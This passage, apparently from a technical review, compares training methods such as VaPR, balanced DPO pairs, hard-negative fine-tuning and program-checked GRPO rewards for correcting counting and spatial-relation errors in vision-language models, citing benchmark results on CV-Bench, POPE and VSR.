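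The table can't show whether counting improved, because Jing and Du combine counting with attributes. If FGAIF's attribute score were 4.92, the same as OmniLMM's, its counting score would be only 1.5. The labels may also have missed numbers. In one example in ChatGPT's instructions, "A horse and several cows feed on hay" is split into facts about a horse, cows and hay, without "several". If ChatGPT treats "four cups" the same way, LLaVA-1.5 never checks the number. Even when LLaVA-1.5 is given a number, it may not check it reliably, since it accepted many false numbers on AMBER.

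The original LLaVA is also a misleading baseline. A version of FGAIF without reinforcement learning scored 1.76 on MMHal-Bench, and its F1 on POPE was 81.0, compared with LLaVA's 66.4. Most of the POPE gain came before the AI feedback, which raised F1 from 81.0 to 83.4. The feedback also cut CHAIRi from 4.8 to 3.9 percent, so the model continued to improve at identifying which objects were present. The student trained only on requests for detailed descriptions, so the gains on MMHal-Bench carried over to a different format.

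Separating the feedback seems to help. The MMHal-Bench score was 2.41 with one general reward model and 3.09 with the three separate ones. Removing only the relation reward lowered the score to 2.64, but without scores by question type, it's unclear whether the drop was largest on spatial questions.

### VaPR: one wrong number in an otherwise identical answer

HSA-DPO took some of its labels from boxes that people had drawn. *VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) needs no judge because it starts from an answer that is supposed to be correct and adds an error. GPT-4o made small changes to the text of 30,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, for example changing "There are three motorcycles in the image" to "There are six motorcycles in the image." The original is the chosen response and the edited version is the rejected one.

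About 17 percent of the pairs concern counting and 13 percent spatial relations. The method relies on the original response being right. Almost any other number will then be wrong, so GPT-4o can write the rejected response without seeing the picture. People who checked 500 pairs against the images accepted 97 percent of the rejected responses as suitable errors.

These pairs solve several problems described earlier. The two responses differ by an average of six word edits, compared with 62 for RLAIF-V's pairs, so training mostly targets the incorrect detail. Inventing an object, such as a dog, doesn't affect which response is preferred, and vague answers get no advantage. The table shows the results on the counting and spatial parts of CV-Bench, which *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) describes as 2,638 manually inspected questions about images from real-world collections.

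| Student | Count before | Count after VaPR | Spatial before | Spatial after VaPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.3% | 57.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 58.8% | 58.9% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 66.6% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 67.0% | 66.6% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.5% | 69.2% | 90.0% | 90.6% |

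Counting and spatial accuracy each rose by an average of 0.9 points. If CV-Bench's four parts are about equally large, each has about 660 questions, and a model's score on one part has a standard error of nearly two points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than that, and most of the changes are positive, so there is probably a real gain, but it is far smaller than one might expect from thousands of pairs aimed at these errors.

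The edits may have been too easy to tell from the originals. In one spatial example, a toilet in the woods becomes a toilet in a tiled bathroom. A student can reject the edited version by recognising trees, without learning anything about left and right. The counting edits might also allow a shortcut. GPT-4o had a list of recently used numbers to avoid, which kept it from always choosing "six". However, of the seven printed examples that replace one exact number of objects with another, six increase the number. If the whole data set is like this, a student can often pick the right response by preferring the smaller number.

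VaPR largely preserved the models' ability to recognise objects. LLaVA-1.5 7B's F1 on POPE fell from 85.9 to 85.4, and the other five models stayed level or improved. In the same evaluation, RLAIF-V's LLaVA-1.5 student fell to 78.9 on POPE, and its overall CV-Bench score fell from 62.1 to 59.8. POPE doesn't measure invented objects in descriptions, so these results don't show that VaPR matches RLAIF-V in avoiding them. VaPR's small gains carried over from full-sentence answers to multiple-choice questions.

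In this training set-up, teaching the six student models to imitate only the chosen (correct) answers lowered the overall CV-Bench score of every model. Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 80.1 to 69.4, while DPO, which also uses the rejected answers, raised its score to 81.1.

### Balanced pairs for left, right, front and behind

Some spatial errors respond much more strongly to training. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, found that a model can correctly choose between "left" and "right", then pick "behind" when that option is added. They call this spatial lexical bias, because the model seems to favor the added word itself.

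The researchers tested nine open models on rendered scenes with two objects and selected 55 extreme cases. Each case combines a model, a set of scenes, a true relation, a wrong option and an added option. When the choices were only the true relation and the wrong option, the model was right every time, in either order. When the third option was added, its accuracy dropped by at least 80 points. The scoring is strict, as a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order of the options.

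Adding an irrelevant word such as "violin" cut accuracy by 17 points on average, compared with 98 points for the spatial word. When the model answered wrongly, a probe could still recover the true relation from the model's internal state 99.8 percent of the time, compared with only 13.7 percent with a blank image. Some of this is unsurprising given the selection, since a model that always answers the two-option question correctly must have the relation available.

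Ma and colleagues then trained the models with DPO on images of a single pair of objects, a torus and a pyramid, in all four relations. The rendering program knew the right answer. Within each set of images and options, every relation appears as the chosen answer exactly as often as the rejected one. This removes a shortcut that can make DPO work without images. Take one image where the answer is "left" and another where it is "right". A student that ignores the images has the same score difference $m = s(\text{left}) - s(\text{right})$ for both, so its total loss is

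$$-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) \;\ge\; 2\log 2.$$

The minimum is at $m = 0$, where the student starts, so the student can lower the loss only by favouring "left" for one image and "right" for the other.

| The 55 selected cases | Accuracy under strict scoring |
|---|---|
| Three options, before training | 2.2% |
| Three options, best of three added instructions | 10.7% |
| Three options, after DPO | 91.7% |
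| Four options, before training | 3.8% |
| Four options, after DPO | 81.6% |

The best instruction was to choose the option that matched the spatial relation in the image, but nearly all the model's errors were still choices of the added word. DPO helped far more than the instruction, and accuracy with two options stayed at 99.9 percent. Training the models to imitate the correct letters worked about as well as DPO for six of the seven models in these cases, so the balanced data may matter more than DPO itself.

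The 55 cases are a narrow set, chosen because the models failed them so consistently. Gains elsewhere were smaller. Averaged over the trained models and six data sets, strict accuracy with four options rose from 27.8 to 62.1 percent. On VSR, which uses photographs, the largest gain was 20.1 points, but no model answered more than 44 percent of the questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options. Accuracy also improved for the relations "on" and "under", which never appeared in training.

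All these tests kept the multiple-choice format. Ma and colleagues also asked for one-word answers without options, but only from untrained models. One of these models answered "right" for all 1,500 images where the correct answer was "front". General abilities, including captioning, changed little after training. The study did not test object hallucination separately, and it did not cover counting.

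### The same questions with three different students

In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) trained three student models on the same 1,996 questions about positions, counts, colours and parts. The answers came from human annotations of photographs. The training method raises the score of a correct answer above the scores of similar wrong ones, as DPO does, though it is a different method.

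| Accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial questions | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Idefics2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| After training on all question types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| After training on spatial questions only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
| After training on the other types only | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

Most of the gain depended on training with spatial questions, so practice at multiple choice doesn't fully explain it. The gain also varied by student model. With the same labels, LLaVA-NeXT gained 23 points and LLaVA-1.5 gained 3. LLaVA-NeXT's higher image resolution may have helped, but the models differ in other ways too.

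These figures average over both orders of the answer options. With the benchmark's original order alone, LLaVA-1.5's gain looked twice as large and Idefics2's disappeared, because the models tend to pick different positions when uncertain. Differences of a point or two on CV-Bench, like most of VaPR's, therefore also need to be checked in both orders.

Training on spatial questions alone raised CV-Bench counting scores by about four points for LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2, but not for LLaVA-1.5. Oddly, training that included counting questions did not improve counting for any of the three models. The spatial gains shrank to about three points at most on VSR's true/false statements, so the new skill depended heavily on the format. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes more often after training.

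Chodavarapu also found that correct labels can do harm if the loss scores the wrong tokens. In the first version of the method, 97 percent of the scored tokens were image placeholders instead of words in the answer, and LLaVA-NeXT's counting accuracy fell from 63.1 to 12.6 percent.

### Rewards from a program

A program can check an answer without a judge if the correct number or position is already known. *Spatial-Zero* (2026) describes this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a replacement for learned reward models and human preferences. For counting, *Reason-RFT* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for the right number of blocks in a synthetic scene and 0 for any other number.

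A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}}$$

Suppose a student answers "three" once and "four" four times, and three is correct. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so "three" gets an advantage of 2 and each "four" gets −0.5. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. A vague answer like "some cups" would get no reward, so training no longer favors vagueness. But an honest "I can't tell" would get no reward either, so this reward also encourages guessing.

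If all the answers in a group are wrong, they get equal rewards and the student learns nothing about the count. When the student is right 10 percent of the time, 41 percent of five-answer groups contain both right and wrong answers. When it is right 1 percent of the time, only 5 percent do. Both figures are better than those for random pairs, which are 18 and 2 percent, but the most persistent errors still provide little training signal.

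Correct rewards also don't guarantee that a student learns from the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), Ye, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems with plain grey images in place of the real ones. When tested with real images, the smaller model still gained about half as much as it did with normal training, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained nearly four fifths as much. In longer runs with real images, the smaller model's geometry accuracy rose from 17.5 to about 44 percent, but it got worse at finding and reading named points in a plot.

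They then made the image necessary for answering by using pairs of plots with the same question but one point moved, which usually changed the answer. A typical question asked for the horizontal coordinate of the lowest point. After training on these pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding and reading such points rose from 42.5 to 87.5 percent on plots more crowded than those it had trained on. Training with grey images produced almost none of this gain. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the language model learned to use information that the encoder already provided.

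The skill carried over to plot-reading tasks built independently of the training data, but plots are very different from photographs. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (2026) covers a task closer to ordinary counting. Its model, trained with program-checked rewards, counted groups of 6 to 10 symbols correctly 49.4 percent of the time, up from 37.5 percent. The average error on these groups fell from 3.8 symbols to 2.2.

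There is less evidence from photographs. *High-Resolution Visual Reasoning via Multi-Turn Grounding-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on 3,000 photographs with marked objects and tested it on a separate counting collection. Rewarding only the right total worked about as well as also rewarding the right locations, and the model learned to mark objects accurately either way. This suggests that a correct count can be a sufficient label, but the study compares two rewards, not a model before and after training. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that was also rewarded for correct counts, but its training included many other tasks and human feedback, so its final scores can't isolate the effect of the count rewards.

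*Trace* (2026) provides broader evidence of transfer. Training on generated visual tasks with exact answers raised the average score across its benchmarks by 3.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, though that average covers many skills besides counting and position. Peinl, Tischler and colleagues (2026) found in *SITUATE* that training Qwen2.5-VL on synthetic scenes improved its counting accuracy on PixMo-Count, a photograph benchmark, but training on PixMo's photographs did not help with the synthetic scenes. They used ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, so their result supports exact labels more than it supports reinforcement learning.

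A reward for the final number or position does not directly penalize invented objects. A student model could therefore get better at counting while again hallucinating some of the objects that earlier training had taught it not to, and only a separate test of its descriptions would reveal this.

### Bad labels, lost information or information left unused

The results on small counts and simple positions mostly favour the third explanation, that the model has the information but doesn't use it. The counting probes support this for up to four objects. The balanced spatial pairs support it more strongly, because training only the language model corrected most of the selected errors. The gains on coordinate plots also came from the language model. Better training data helped in these cases, so the errors were not caused only by limits in the student's vision.

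VaPR is evidence that poor labels are not the only cause of these errors. Its labels were mostly correct and specifically covered counts and positions, yet accuracy barely changed, perhaps partly because its edits were easy. mDPO scored higher on counting with the same preference pairs, which also suggests that the loss matters, although the gain could be due to chance. FGAIF's spatial result is weak evidence that better feedback is the remedy, but its grouped scores don't show whether this holds for counting.

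LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-1.5 gained different amounts from training on identical questions, which shows that the model being trained can limit what good labels achieve. Counting larger groups may be closer to a real limit of perception. Even with rewards based on the exact number, the model trained on technical drawings miscounted about half of the groups of 6 to 10 symbols.
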